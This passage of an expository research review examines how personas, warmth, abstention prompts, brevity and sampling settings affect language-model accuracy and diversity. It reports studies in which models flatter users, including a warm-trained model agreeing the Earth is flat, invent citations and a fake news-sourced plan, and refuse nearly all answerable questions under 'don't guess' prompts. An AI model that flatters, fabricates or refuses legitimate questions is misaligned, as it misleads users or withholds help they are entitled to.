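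Simhi and colleagues also give some evidence that the correct answers were still available to the models. They used activation steering to push the models toward factual answers, which corrected 14 to 18 percent of the TriviaQA errors that arose under persona prompts, compared with 6 to 7 percent for questions the models had never answered correctly. A change of mode could in principle correct the errors that arose under persona prompts, but even this direct intervention in the model left most of them uncorrected.

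### Longer answers and unsupported details

Open-ended questions leave more room for invention than quiz questions with one-word answers. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 open-ended questions about medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The model had no role in one condition and a generic expert role in another. In two more, an automatic search chose one of 38 detailed roles, such as cardiologist or corporate lawyer. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 with the condition hidden.

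Accuracy hardly changed, scoring 4.05 with no role and with the generic expert, and 3.99 and 4.01 with the detailed roles. Apparent expertise rose from 3.64 to as much as 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to as little as 4.51. The detailed roles also made the answers much longer, with more caveats and technical terms. A reader would probably find these answers more authoritative although they were no more accurate, which is worrying if the reader has lost track of what is fiction. However, a model's grade for accuracy is a rough measure, and one false citation in a long, otherwise sound answer might barely change it.

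Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, come closer to measuring fabrication. They took tasks from real conversations in which users had given a chatbot a role, and had eight models do each task with and without the role. A judge model then checked each answer for unsupported concrete details, such as citations, statistics, web addresses and quotations. In one example, the task is to write a hospital guideline for treating heart failure. The answer without a role is generic, while the "cardiologist" answer has more expert depth but includes a fabricated reference.

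On average, though, the effect was small. Six of the eight models scored worse on unsupported details when given a role, but the largest drop was 2.5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.0 point worse, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.9 points better. Ji and colleagues conclude that roles increase unsupported detail, which is a stronger claim than these numbers justify. The judge also did not look anything up, so it could penalize a model for citing a real study from memory, and it might miss a false statement without such details.

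Ji and colleagues found a far larger effect on instruction-following. Each task came with simple rules that software can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. When given a role, every model followed these rules less often, by 17 to 30 points. This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' conjecture that personas strengthen instruction-following but weaken recall. Both could be right if the model follows the persona's description so closely that it neglects the rest of the prompt. In that case, if the novelist writes "stay in character, but give only real medical facts", the model may follow the first half of her instruction better than the second. Ji and colleagues did not test a rule about facts, so this is an extrapolation from word limits and comma bans.

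The role also raised the judge's rating of factual correctness by up to 9 points in seven of the eight models, and lowered it by 4.6 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Hu and colleagues' title, which states without qualification that expert personas damage accuracy, is therefore too general. Their evidence comes mostly from small models choosing between fixed options. When larger models write full answers to real requests, an expert role can apparently add both relevant knowledge and the occasional invented source.

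### Fictional characters and warm personalities

Expert personas such as a cardiologist are supposed to be right, so results for them may not carry over to fictional characters like the Victorian physician, who is supposed to be wrong about opium. Tests of fictional role-play also often measure something other than factual accuracy. *FURINA* (2025), a benchmark for role-playing models, follows earlier work in treating hallucination as a departure from the character. It checks whether the model correctly recalls facts about a well-known character, or stays consistent with the description of a newly invented one. By this standard, a physician in 1870s London who recommended today's dose would presumably be hallucinating, and one who confidently prescribed laudanum would not. A high score suggests that the novelist's dialogue will be convincing, but it doesn't measure whether she can trust the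 medical information.

The evidence is better for warm personalities like those companion apps offer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real chatbot conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer tone while preserving their content. They trained five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the result and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and the gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a user who is feeling down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model agrees.

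Most of the warm models scored about the same as the originals on MMLU. This is another reason not to rely on multiple-choice tests, which can miss errors that appear when a model answers in its own words.

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this kind of training from role-play because the warm model still presents itself as an AI assistant. They also tried asking for warmth in a system prompt, which is closer to what a user can do. This produced fewer errors than training did, with more variation between models, but one model's accuracy still fell by up to 14 points when users stated a false belief. Sturgeon and colleagues similarly found that models keep to a character less firmly when it comes from a prompt than when it comes from training. In both cases, a user can remove the prompted version more easily.

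Researchers dispute whether the warmth itself causes the errors. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on conversations from the same source, both with replies rewritten to be warm and with the original replies. Training on the original replies did comparable damage. On a test of common misconceptions, for example, Llama's accuracy fell from 74 to 65 percent with either version. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between chatty training conversations and short factual tests.

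Ibrahim and colleagues had run a similar check, training three of their models on the same conversations in a cold, neutral tone, and found little or no loss of accuracy. The results may differ because they ran that check only on their larger models, whereas Shi and colleagues used small ones and about ten times as many conversations. Perhaps any such training harms a small model, while warmth does additional harm that is easier to see in a large one. Nobody has yet run both controls on the same models.

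Shi and colleagues also tested system prompts without any training. One prompt, a simple form of mode separation, instructs the model to be clear, accurate and concise on factual questions and to acknowledge the user's feelings briefly on emotional ones. They compared it with a plain prompt that forbids emotional language and with one that calls for warmth in every response.

| Model and test | Plain | Warm everywhere | Warm only for feelings |
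|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini: trivia | 73.2% | 62.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4o mini: misconceptions | 82.0% | 80.9% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o mini: medicine | 75.6% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini: empathy (1–5) | 3.67 | 4.34 | 3.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: trivia | 66.4% | 69.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: misconceptions | 74.3% | 57.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: medicine | 55.0% | 42.6% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: empathy (1–5) | 3.47 | 4.67 | 3.64 |

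The divided prompt did at least as well as the plain one on every factual test, and it avoided the large losses seen when the prompt asked for warmth everywhere. Part of GPT-4o mini's 11-point loss on trivia may be an artifact of the scoring, which required an exact match, so a friendly paraphrase of the right answer would count as wrong. On the other two tests, which were multiple-choice, it lost about 1 and 2 points. Llama's losses of 16 and 12 points on those tests are harder to explain this way.

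The division worked less well in the other direction. GPT-4o mini's empathy score on counseling questions was lower with the divided prompt than with the plain one, even though the plain prompt prohibited all supportive remarks. Shi and colleagues think that the model also followed the instruction not to add "unnecessary warmth" when it responded to people in distress. If a rule for factual answers can affect other responses in this way, the novelist who adds one to her system prompt may find that it also makes her fictional physician duller.

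## Experiments on instructions for a factual mode

Taking the physician out of the conversation does not stop the guessing that Kalai and colleagues attribute to training, so a factual mode also needs an instruction such as "say so if you don't know". Several recent experiments test such instructions, but they ask their questions with no story beforehand. They show what a factual mode might do for the novelist once she is in it, but not how well it works after forty exchanges of fiction.

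### The I-CALM prompt

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a prompt with three components, each modeled on something people consider before they answer a question. The first is an instruction to state confidence in each answer as a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to make the model assess what it knows. The second is a set of payoffs meant to make it weigh the consequences: +1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". The third is a list of five principles: truthfulness, humility, evidence, responsibility and clarity. Nobody trains the model on its score, so the payoffs can work only as words in the prompt.

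For a model that simply wanted the most points, these payoffs would set an exact threshold. Write *α* for the reward for a correct answer, *β* for the penalty for a wrong one, *γ* for the reward for abstaining and *p* for the probability that the model's answer is right. Answering earns *αp* − *β*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than abstaining earns when

*p* > (*β* + *γ*) / (*α* + *β*)

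With Zong and colleagues' numbers this comes to 1.4/2, so the model should answer only when it is more than 70 percent sure.

### Which answers the model withholds

Zong and colleagues used a two-stage protocol because coverage and the false-answer rate do not show which answers a model withholds. The model first answers or says "I don't know". If it abstains, it must give its best guess, and the researchers check whether the guess is right.

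Let *S* = 1 if the model answers in the first stage and 0 if it abstains. Let *C* = 1 if its answer, or its guess after abstaining, is correct, and 0 if not. The main measures are then:

coverage = P(*S* = 1)

false-answer rate = P(*C* = 0 | *S* = 1)

error capture = P(*S* = 0 | *C* = 0)

correct-answer retention = P(*S* = 1 | *C* = 1)

abstention quality *J* = error capture + correct-answer retention − 1

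Error capture is the share of wrong answers the model withheld, and retention is the share of right answers it gave. A model that abstained at random on 70 percent of questions would capture 70 percent of its errors but retain 30 percent of its correct answers, so its *J* would be 0. A model that withheld every wrong answer and no right ones would score 1.

The protocol is an imperfect simulation of ordinary use because a single prompt covers both stages. When the model answers "I don't know", its instructions already include a chance to guess afterward. It might abstain less readily without that chance.

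### What happened to 1,000 questions

The main test used PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. Zong and colleagues compared I-CALM with four alternatives. One prompt only asked the question. Another gave the model permission to abstain, telling it to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know. For the confidence cutoff, the researchers asked the model for an answer and its confidence, then kept as many of the most confident answers as I-CALM had produced. The token-probability cutoff worked the same way but used the probability the model had assigned to the words of each answer. The researchers could access those probabilities only for Llama, where this cutoff had a false-answer rate of 60.5 percent, compared with 57.1 percent for the confidence cutoff. The table omits the token-probability cutoff and converts the other published rates into approximate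 counts per 1,000 questions.

| Model | Method | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No instruction | 970 | 453 | 517 |
| GPT-5 mini | Plain permission | 290 | 226 | 64 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 564 | 364 | 200 |
| GPT-5 mini | Confidence cutoff | 564 | 382 | 182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | No instruction | 999 | 555 | 444 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain permission | 704 | 475 | 229 |
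| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 706 | 479 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Confidence cutoff | 706 | 473 | 233 |
| Llama 3 8B | No instruction | 963 | 305 | 658 |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain permission | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 447 | 217 | 230 |
| Llama 3 8B | Confidence cutoff | 447 | 192 | 255 |

With no instruction, GPT-5 mini gets more than half of its answers wrong and almost never admits ignorance. Plain permission to do so removes most of the wrong answers but also halves the right ones, from about 453 to 226. I-CALM falls between the two, withholding 317 wrong answers and losing 89 right ones compared with no instruction. Going from I-CALM to plain permission removes another 136 wrong answers but loses 138 right ones, so the extra caution is hardly selective. The novelist might accept that exchange when asking about a dose of laudanum, but probably not when asking about the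 price of a cab in 1870s London.

GPT-5 mini's best guesses after "I don't know" were right 36 percent of the time under plain permission (about 257 of 710) and 20 percent of the time under I-CALM (about 86 of 436). A novelist who used the I-CALM prompt would see the guess with a warning in front of it, which gives her more information than a bare refusal, provided she takes the warning seriously.

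The three models responded very differently to the same instruction. When told to say "I don't know" if they truly didn't know, Gemini still answered 704 questions, GPT-5 mini answered 290, and Llama answered 2. Llama had answered about 305 correctly without the instruction, so the instruction suppressed nearly all of its correct answers. These differences were not predictable from the wording, so an instruction that works as a factual mode in one assistant may do little in another and stop a third from answering almost anything.

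I-CALM avoided Llama's collapse, but its advantage over simpler methods varied by model. On Gemini it did about as well as plain permission. On GPT-5 mini the confidence cutoff did better, with a false-answer rate of 32.3 percent against I-CALM's 35.5 percent for the same number of answers. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved abstention quality over the confidence cutoff by an average of 28.7 percent across the three models. Most of that gain came from Llama, the oldest and weakest of the three, where abstention quality improved by about 78 percent. It improved by 16 percent on Gemini and fell by 8 percent on GPT-5 mini.

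None of these methods helps much when the model knows very little. On SimpleQA-Verified, a harder set of factual questions, GPT-5 mini with no instruction answered every question and got 87.3 percent wrong. With I-CALM, it answered only 73.6 percent of the questions but still got 87.1 percent of those wrong. This matters to anyone researching a historical novel, because the details she most needs to look up may be just as obscure.

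### What the payoffs and principles do

Zong and colleagues removed parts of the prompt one at a time to find out which ones mattered. These figures are for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, again per 1,000 questions.

| Prompt | Answered | Right | Wrong | Abstention quality *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 564 | 364 | 200 | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 760 | 433 | 327 | 0.33 |
| Without confidence | 250 | 185 | 65 | 0.30 |
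| Without principles | 689 | 401 | 288 | 0.38 |

Asking for a confidence number made the model answer more often. Without that request, the payoffs and principles together did slightly worse than plain permission to abstain, with fewer right answers and about as many wrong ones. The five principles are general and never mention abstaining, but adding them removed 88 wrong answers and only 37 right ones. They are the part of I-CALM most like what a user might write to declare a factual mode. The result suggests that a few sentences about honesty and evidence can help when the prompt also allows the model to say "I don't know". Simhi and colleagues found that demands for truth alone produced about as many errors as ordinary requests.

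The payoffs changed the model's behavior, but not as much as the arithmetic implied. In the version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100. By the formula above, the model should then have answered only when it was more than 99 percent sure, but its false-answer rate barely changed, from 41.8 to 42.5 percent. They also tried giving 40 points for abstaining and only 1 for a correct answer, so that abstaining always scored higher than answering. The model became more cautious, and its false-answer rate fell to 28.5 percent, but it still gave about two thirds of the answers it had right.

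Smaller changes had no consistent effect. In the full prompt, raising the reward for abstaining from 0.2 to 0.8 points lifts the break-even confidence from 60 to 90 percent. GPT-5 mini's coverage should have dropped, but it rose slightly, from 58.9 to 60.5 percent. Zong and colleagues present the payoffs as a way for developers to choose how cautious a model should be. On this evidence, mentioning a reward for "I don't know" makes the model more cautious, but developers can't rely on the size of the reward to control how cautious it becomes. By the full prompt's own scoring, GPT-5 mini would also have earned fewer points with I-CALM, about 338 per 1,000 questions, than the 400 it would have earned by answering "I don't know" to all of them.

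The success of the confidence cutoff suggests a simpler approach, in which the novelist asks for a confidence level with each factual answer and checks elsewhere any answer rated below, say, 0.8. How well this works depends on the model. Under I-CALM, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of about 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and about 50 for Llama.

### An instruction compared with an outside check

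An instruction relies on the model to recognize what it doesn't know. Hintsanen compared this approach with having separate software check each answer before the user sees it. The study tested three older OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) on 50 questions in five groups of ten. Most questions came with a short text to answer from. In one group, the text contained the answer. In the other four, it was missing or irrelevant, contained two contradictory sources, covered the topic without giving the answer, or came with pressure to sound confident.

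The outside check, which Hintsanen calls a gate, scores each answer on three signals between 0 and 1. *A* is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority. *P* is the similarity between the model's replies to the original question and to a reworded one. *C* is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The gate combines them into a support deficit,

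*D* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*) / 3

and blocks the answer if *D* is above 0.55.

As with GPT-4o, the instruction eliminated GPT-4o mini's unwarranted answers but caused one needless refusal. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it cut unwarranted answers from 50 to 6 percent of the questions. The gate was less effective, letting through unwarranted answers on 18 to 24 percent of the questions, depending on the model, but it never blocked an answer that the text supported.

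Most of the gate's failures came from contradictory sources, where it let through seven of ten unwarranted answers from GPT-4o and from GPT-4o mini. The models had picked one source and repeated it consistently. An answer with *A* = 0.67, *P* = 0.46 and *C* = 0.26, the lowest values Hintsanen reports for these cases, has a deficit of about 0.54 and just passes. The gate measures whether an answer is stable and echoes the text, which can also be true of a false answer. If a product applied such a gate to the novelist's chat and counted the story as supplied text, the physician's lines would presumably help the Victorian dose pass.

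Hintsanen argues that good control needs both safeguards, but the results on the 50 questions barely support this. The combination scored the same as the instruction alone for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and prevented one more unwarranted answer for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A further test of 100 questions gives better evidence for the gate. The models received no text, and Hintsanen counted any answer as a failure. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained every time, as instructed, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did so only 62 times, while the gate blocked 98 to 100 answers from each model. Some of that success follows from the formula. With no text, *C* is zero, so an answer passes only if *A* and *P* add up to at least 1.35 out of a possible 2. The test also treats a correct answer from memory as a hallucination. That standard suits a company chatbot that should answer only from the company's documents, but in a general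 assistant it would block most of what the novelist wants to know.

### Caution on questions the model could answer

Most of Hintsanen's questions called for abstention, and other studies with this design also make instructions look very effective. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave models photographs and instructions that a robot should not carry out as given, such as an order to hand over "my favorite drink" when several drinks were on the table. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, adding an abstention policy to the system prompt raised the share of correct abstentions from 15.4 to 88.3 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini, and from 18.2 to 90.8 percent for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6. Current models evidently follow such policies, but because every instruction in the set called for abstention, the experiment could not test whether the policy would also stop the robot from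 carrying out instructions it should follow, such as picking up a cup.

One of their results applies to the novelist's question about the dose. Before any policy was in place, six models abstained on average in only 2.6 percent of cases where an instruction could refer to several objects. They mostly picked one object and went ahead. A model that did the same with text would choose one meaning of "today" in her question and answer without asking which she meant.

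*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tested how an instruction not to guess affects both answerable and unanswerable questions. LLaVA 1.6, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images, was given multiple-choice questions about pictures, with "Unanswerable" as one of the options. The researchers then added an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the picture didn't support an answer, ending with "Do not guess or hallucinate an answer." The model's success rate rose from 33.2 to 93.8 percent on unanswerable questions but fell from 37.5 to 6.1 percent on answerable ones. It was choosing "Unanswerable" almost every time and had not become better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

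Hasanov and colleagues describe the effect of such prompts as "a broad shift towards caution". The shift is sometimes less destructive. On a second image benchmark, which pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version, the same prompt increased the share of pairs that LLaVA handled correctly in two of three categories. On text-only mathematics problems, a similar prompt lowered the score of the small model Qwen3.5-2B by about 4 points on answerable questions and raised it by 11 on unanswerable ones.

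The researchers' own method steers internal features linked to abstaining and answering, and steers more strongly when the abstention features are already active. On the first image benchmark, it raised LLaVA's success on unanswerable questions to 50.3 percent, while success on answerable ones fell only to 31.5 percent. This balance is better than the prompt achieved but still poor in absolute terms. Chat users also have no access to such controls.

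### Instructions to be brief

People often want a factual mode to be short as well as accurate, but Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) found in *Phare* that brevity can make a model less truthful. They drew questions in English, French and Spanish from satirical websites and misleading forum posts, so that each assumed something untrue. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won the elections. A model replied that Italy would send its Carabinieri under a confidential plan called "Colère", and attributed this to *Le Monde*.

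The researchers asked 17 models these questions with both neutral system prompts and prompts that requested short answers, such as "Answer the question briefly". A panel of three other models judged the replies. Instructions to be brief significantly reduced resistance to the misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20 percent.

Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, suggests that rejecting a false assumption takes more words than inventing an answer, because the model has to point out the assumption and explain what is wrong with it, while an invented answer fits in a single phrase. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, but the explanation would account for an apparent conflict with Shi and colleagues, whose divided prompt included an instruction to answer factual questions concisely and did no harm. Their tests used ordinary trivia and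 multiple-choice questions, which leave little to rebut.

False assumptions in a user's question are a particular danger after a model has written fiction. Suppose a model invents the hospital where a novelist's physician character trained, and the novelist later forgets that it is fictional and asks what year it opened. A prompt that demands a short answer pushes the model toward giving a year. It would be safer to instruct the model to check the assumptions in her question first, even if that makes the answer longer.

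A user's tone may also affect whether a model corrects a false claim. Le Jeune and colleagues varied how confidently users stated false claims to the models. Ten of the 17 models were significantly less likely to correct a claim that began with words like "I firmly believe that" than one that began with "Could it be true that", with drops of up to 15 percent.

### The choice of model and the choice of prompt

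A user who wants fewer invented facts can change the instruction or change the assistant. The testing firm Artificial Analysis provides the best current comparison of assistants, because it gives every model the same factual instruction. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the test, which has 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The system prompt asks for the answer alone and adds that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. They define a "hallucination rate" as

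*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

where *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones and *a* the number of abstentions. It shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, so "guessing rate" is a clearer name.

Guessing rates differ widely among leading models, even though all were given the same sentence about admitting ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put the rate at 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm's current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also lists 4 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

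A low guessing rate doesn't mean that a model's answers are usually right. In Jackson and colleagues' original results, GPT-5 at high effort answered 39 percent of the questions correctly and guessed on 81 percent of the rest. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16 percent correctly but guessed on just 26 percent of the rest. Per 1,000 questions, that is about 390 right and 494 wrong answers for GPT-5, and 160 right and 218 wrong for Haiku. Leaving aside partially correct answers, 56 percent of GPT-5's answers and 58 percent of Haiku's are wrong. Haiku gives far fewer wrong answers in total, but a user has no more reason to believe an answer from Haiku than one from GPT-5.

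A model with a high guessing rate can also give few wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, has the highest accuracy on the current test, at 79 percent. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, is 67, so it must answer about 12 percent of all the questions wrongly. That implies a guessing rate of roughly 57 percent, close to the top of the range. Yet only about 13 percent of the answers it gives are wrong, because it can answer most questions correctly and seldom has to guess. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest guessing rate, at 8 percent.

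In the I-CALM experiment, GPT-5 mini's guessing rate on PopQA, by the same definition, was about 95 percent with no instruction, 31 percent with I-CALM and 8 percent with plain permission. Changing the prompt therefore changed this model's guessing rate by more than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The two tests use different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the prompt clearly has more than a minor effect.

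The effect of a given prompt still depends on the model, as Llama's two answers show, and the number of facts available depends on the model alone. A user who can choose between models should probably start with the one that has the most knowledge of her subject, then adjust the instruction until the model abstains about as often as she wants. She can test this with a dozen questions whose answers she already knows, as long as the model would be expected to answer some of them correctly and not others.

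### Why an instruction adds no knowledge

A factual instruction changes when the model answers but has little effect on what it knows. The I-CALM experiment showed this with GPT-5 mini by forcing it to guess when it had withheld an answer. Counting answers and guesses together, the model was right on about 483 of 1,000 questions under plain permission, 465 when the prompt asked only for an answer and a confidence, and 450 under I-CALM. With no instruction, it gave 453 right answers. The number of answers it gave ranged from 290 to 970 depending on the prompt, while the number it could get right varied much less.

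Such an instruction is therefore useful against one of the novelist's two risks. If the model has no real guideline to cite for a safe dose, permission to say so may stop it from inventing one. The other risk is that it gives the Victorian dose as though it were current. An instruction not to guess depends on the model being uncertain, and a model still playing the physician may be certain what a physician of the 1870s would prescribe. None of these experiments tested that case. To guard against it, the novelist would also have to tell the model that the story is over and that she wants a dose that is safe by present-day standards.

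## Experiments on creative settings, mode collapse and diversity

There is another argument for separate modes if lively fiction needs a setting that makes factual answers worse, such as a high temperature. In that case, the novelist should not use that setting for her questions about laudanum. The argument is weaker if she can get varied fiction without that setting, although she could still mistake the physician's lines for fact.

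### How training narrows a model's output

Commercial assistants often write nearly the same story each time they are given the same prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked a model for stories beginning "Without a goodbye". All three of their sample stories open with a woman named Elara vanishing from the bed she shared with a man named Liam. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to simulate 600 rolls of a die, 297 of the rolls were 4s and one number never came up.

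This loss of variety is called mode collapse. The pseudonymous writer Janus gave an early description of it in the 2022 LessWrong post *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Janus noticed that an OpenAI model kept giving almost the same reply to requests with many acceptable replies, such as a request for a random number. Janus first attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses and training rewards the kinds they prefer. But it turned out that OpenAI had not trained that model this way.

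Zhang and colleagues nonetheless trace much of the problem to human ratings. They argue that people tend to prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better, which they call typicality bias. Write *π*₀(*y*|*x*) for the probability that the base model, before any training on ratings, gives response *y* to request *x*. Write *u*(*x*, *y*) for how good the response really is. The reward that training uses is then

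*r*(*x*, *y*) = *u*(*x*, *y*) + *α* log *π*₀(*y*|*x*)

where *α* is the strength of the bias. (A noise term that depends only on the request cancels out later.) Training looks for the model *π* with the highest average reward, minus a penalty *β* for each unit of distance from the base model. This problem has a known solution:

*π*(*y*|*x*) ∝ *π*₀(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*)

Substituting the biased reward turns the *α* term into an extra power of *π*₀:

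*π*(*y*|*x*) ∝ *π*₀(*y*|*x*)^*γ* · exp(*u*(*x*, *y*)/*β*), with *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*

If several responses are equally good, they share the same last factor, so only the power *γ* matters. Any bias makes *γ* greater than 1, which favors the responses that were already most likely. Suppose the physician's scene could open in four equally good ways. With invented values of *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 0.1, *γ* is 5.

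| Opening | Base model | After training, *γ* = 2 | After training, *γ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 53% | 79% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 19% |
| C | 20% | 13% | 2.5% |
| D | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |

The raters in this example only mildly prefer what is familiar, yet opening D falls from one story in ten to about one in a thousand.

To check that the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct. They found that raters tended to judge the response with the higher probability under a base model as more helpful, with an estimated *α* of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. But equally correct responses can still differ in quality. Predictable text may also be clearer, in which case some of the measured bias is a reasonable preference.

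Typicality bias also can't be the whole cause. The researchers measured the diversity of poems at successive stages in the training of Tulu 3, an open model. The base model scored 45.4 percent. Training on example conversations lowered the score to 20.8 percent, and preference training then lowered it to 10.8 percent. The model lost about 25 of the 35 points before it was trained on any ratings, which fits the correction to Janus's account.

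### What temperature can restore

Temperature also raises probabilities to a power, so the sharpening in the table is equivalent to sampling whole responses at a temperature of 1/*γ*. A temperature of 5 applied to whole responses would exactly undo a *γ* of 5. But the software applies temperature to one token at a time, so a setting of 5 would produce gibberish, because it would flatten the difference between good and bad continuations as well as the difference between familiar and unfamiliar ones.

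For example, suppose the only word that fits a sentence has a probability of 99 percent, and 100,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 1 percent equally. The combined probability of the unsuitable tokens rises to 13 percent at a temperature of 1.2 and to 97 percent at a temperature of 2.

A moderate increase in temperature avoids this but restores little variety. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to name a US state 500 times, it answered California 95 percent of the time, Texas 4.8 percent and Ohio 0.2 percent. If each name were a single token, multiplying the temperature by 1.4 would still leave California at about 88 percent. The other 47 states never appeared in the sample, so they would presumably remain very rare.

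It is harder to establish how much higher temperatures reduce accuracy. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, state that temperatures of about 0.1 to 0.5 give accurate but repetitive text, while temperatures of 1 to 2 bring frequent hallucinations. They cite earlier work for this and report no measurements. Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.4 to 1.4, but only for poems, where they measured diversity and quality.

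The effect of temperature on accuracy seems to depend on whether the model's most probable answer is right. If the right answer has a probability of 60 percent and two wrong ones have 25 and 15, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 reduces the chance of a right answer from 81 to 51 percent. If a wrong answer has the 60 percent and the right one has the 25, the same change raises the chance of a right answer from 14 to 29 percent. Over an equal mix of such questions, accuracy falls only from 47 to 40 percent. A low temperature is still the better choice for facts, but it makes the model repeat its confident errors more consistently. Glazer and colleagues' models made many mistakes on trivia even though they always gave their most probable answer.

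### Asking for a distribution

Verbalized Sampling is meant to recover variety through the prompt alone. The system prompt instructs the model to write five possible responses to each request, each with a numerical probability, and to sample them at random from either the full range of possible responses or the unlikely ones, such as those with a probability below 0.10.

The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. For "tell me a joke about coffee", that is one particular joke, but for a request for five jokes with probabilities, it is a varied set. In the test with US states, the probabilities Claude Sonnet 4 gave were close to each state name's frequency in a large collection of web text.

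With this method, the stories that began "Without a goodbye" were about an email from a departing friend, the last star going out, and a disc jockey collapsing mid-song. Zhang and colleagues converted each response into a numerical summary of its meaning and scored diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between responses. The table shows these scores, averaged across models, next to the results of a separate test of factual accuracy.

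| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes | Factual questions: top answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 11.4% | 22.2% | 30.0% | 31.0% |
| Reason first, then answer | 12.2% | 23.2% | 39.9% | 34.2% |
| Ask for several responses | 18.3% | 29.6% | 58.8% | 31.3% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 21.9% | 34.7% | 62.5% | 32.9% |
| Verbalized Sampling with reasoning | 25.8% | 38.2% | 62.9% | 34.8% |

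The basic version of Verbalized Sampling raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over an ordinary request. Much of that gain came from asking for several responses at once, since requesting a list without probabilities achieved 59 percent of the gain for stories, 66 percent for poems and 89 percent for jokes. Human readers rated pairs of jokes on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), giving 1.83 with the ordinary request, 2.93 with the list and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling. For stories, the list barely helped (2.76, against 2.74 for the ordinary request), while Verbalized Sampling reached 3.06.

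The list and the basic version of Verbalized Sampling both lowered the quality grades that another model gave the writing, though less so for larger models. The version with reasoning slightly raised the larger models' grades. Verbalized Sampling gave a better balance of diversity and quality than the ordinary request across the range of temperatures, so a writer can combine it with changes in temperature.

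Verbalized Sampling can also make simulated people less uniform. Nine models played people whom another model tried to persuade to donate to Save the Children. With ordinary prompting, their donations differed greatly from those of the real participants whose personas they had adopted. The gap between the two distributions was 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the better version of Verbalized Sampling reduced it to 0.20. The characters also resisted more and changed their minds more often. This might help a novelist whose physician character always reacts in the same way.

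### Whether the variety cost accuracy

The factual column in the table comes from 300 questions in SimpleQA, a collection of short questions with one right answer each. Zhang and colleagues drew 30 questions from each of ten subject areas and asked nine models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 235B. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. When the prompt produced several answers, the researchers scored the one with the highest stated probability.

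Average accuracy was slightly higher with Verbalized Sampling than with the ordinary request, though some models improved and others got worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 18.3 to 25.0 percent with the basic version, and Qwen3 fell from 41.6 to 38.1 percent. With 300 questions, a change of 3 or 4 points in one model could easily be chance, but the average across nine models did not fall, so a large general loss of accuracy is unlikely.

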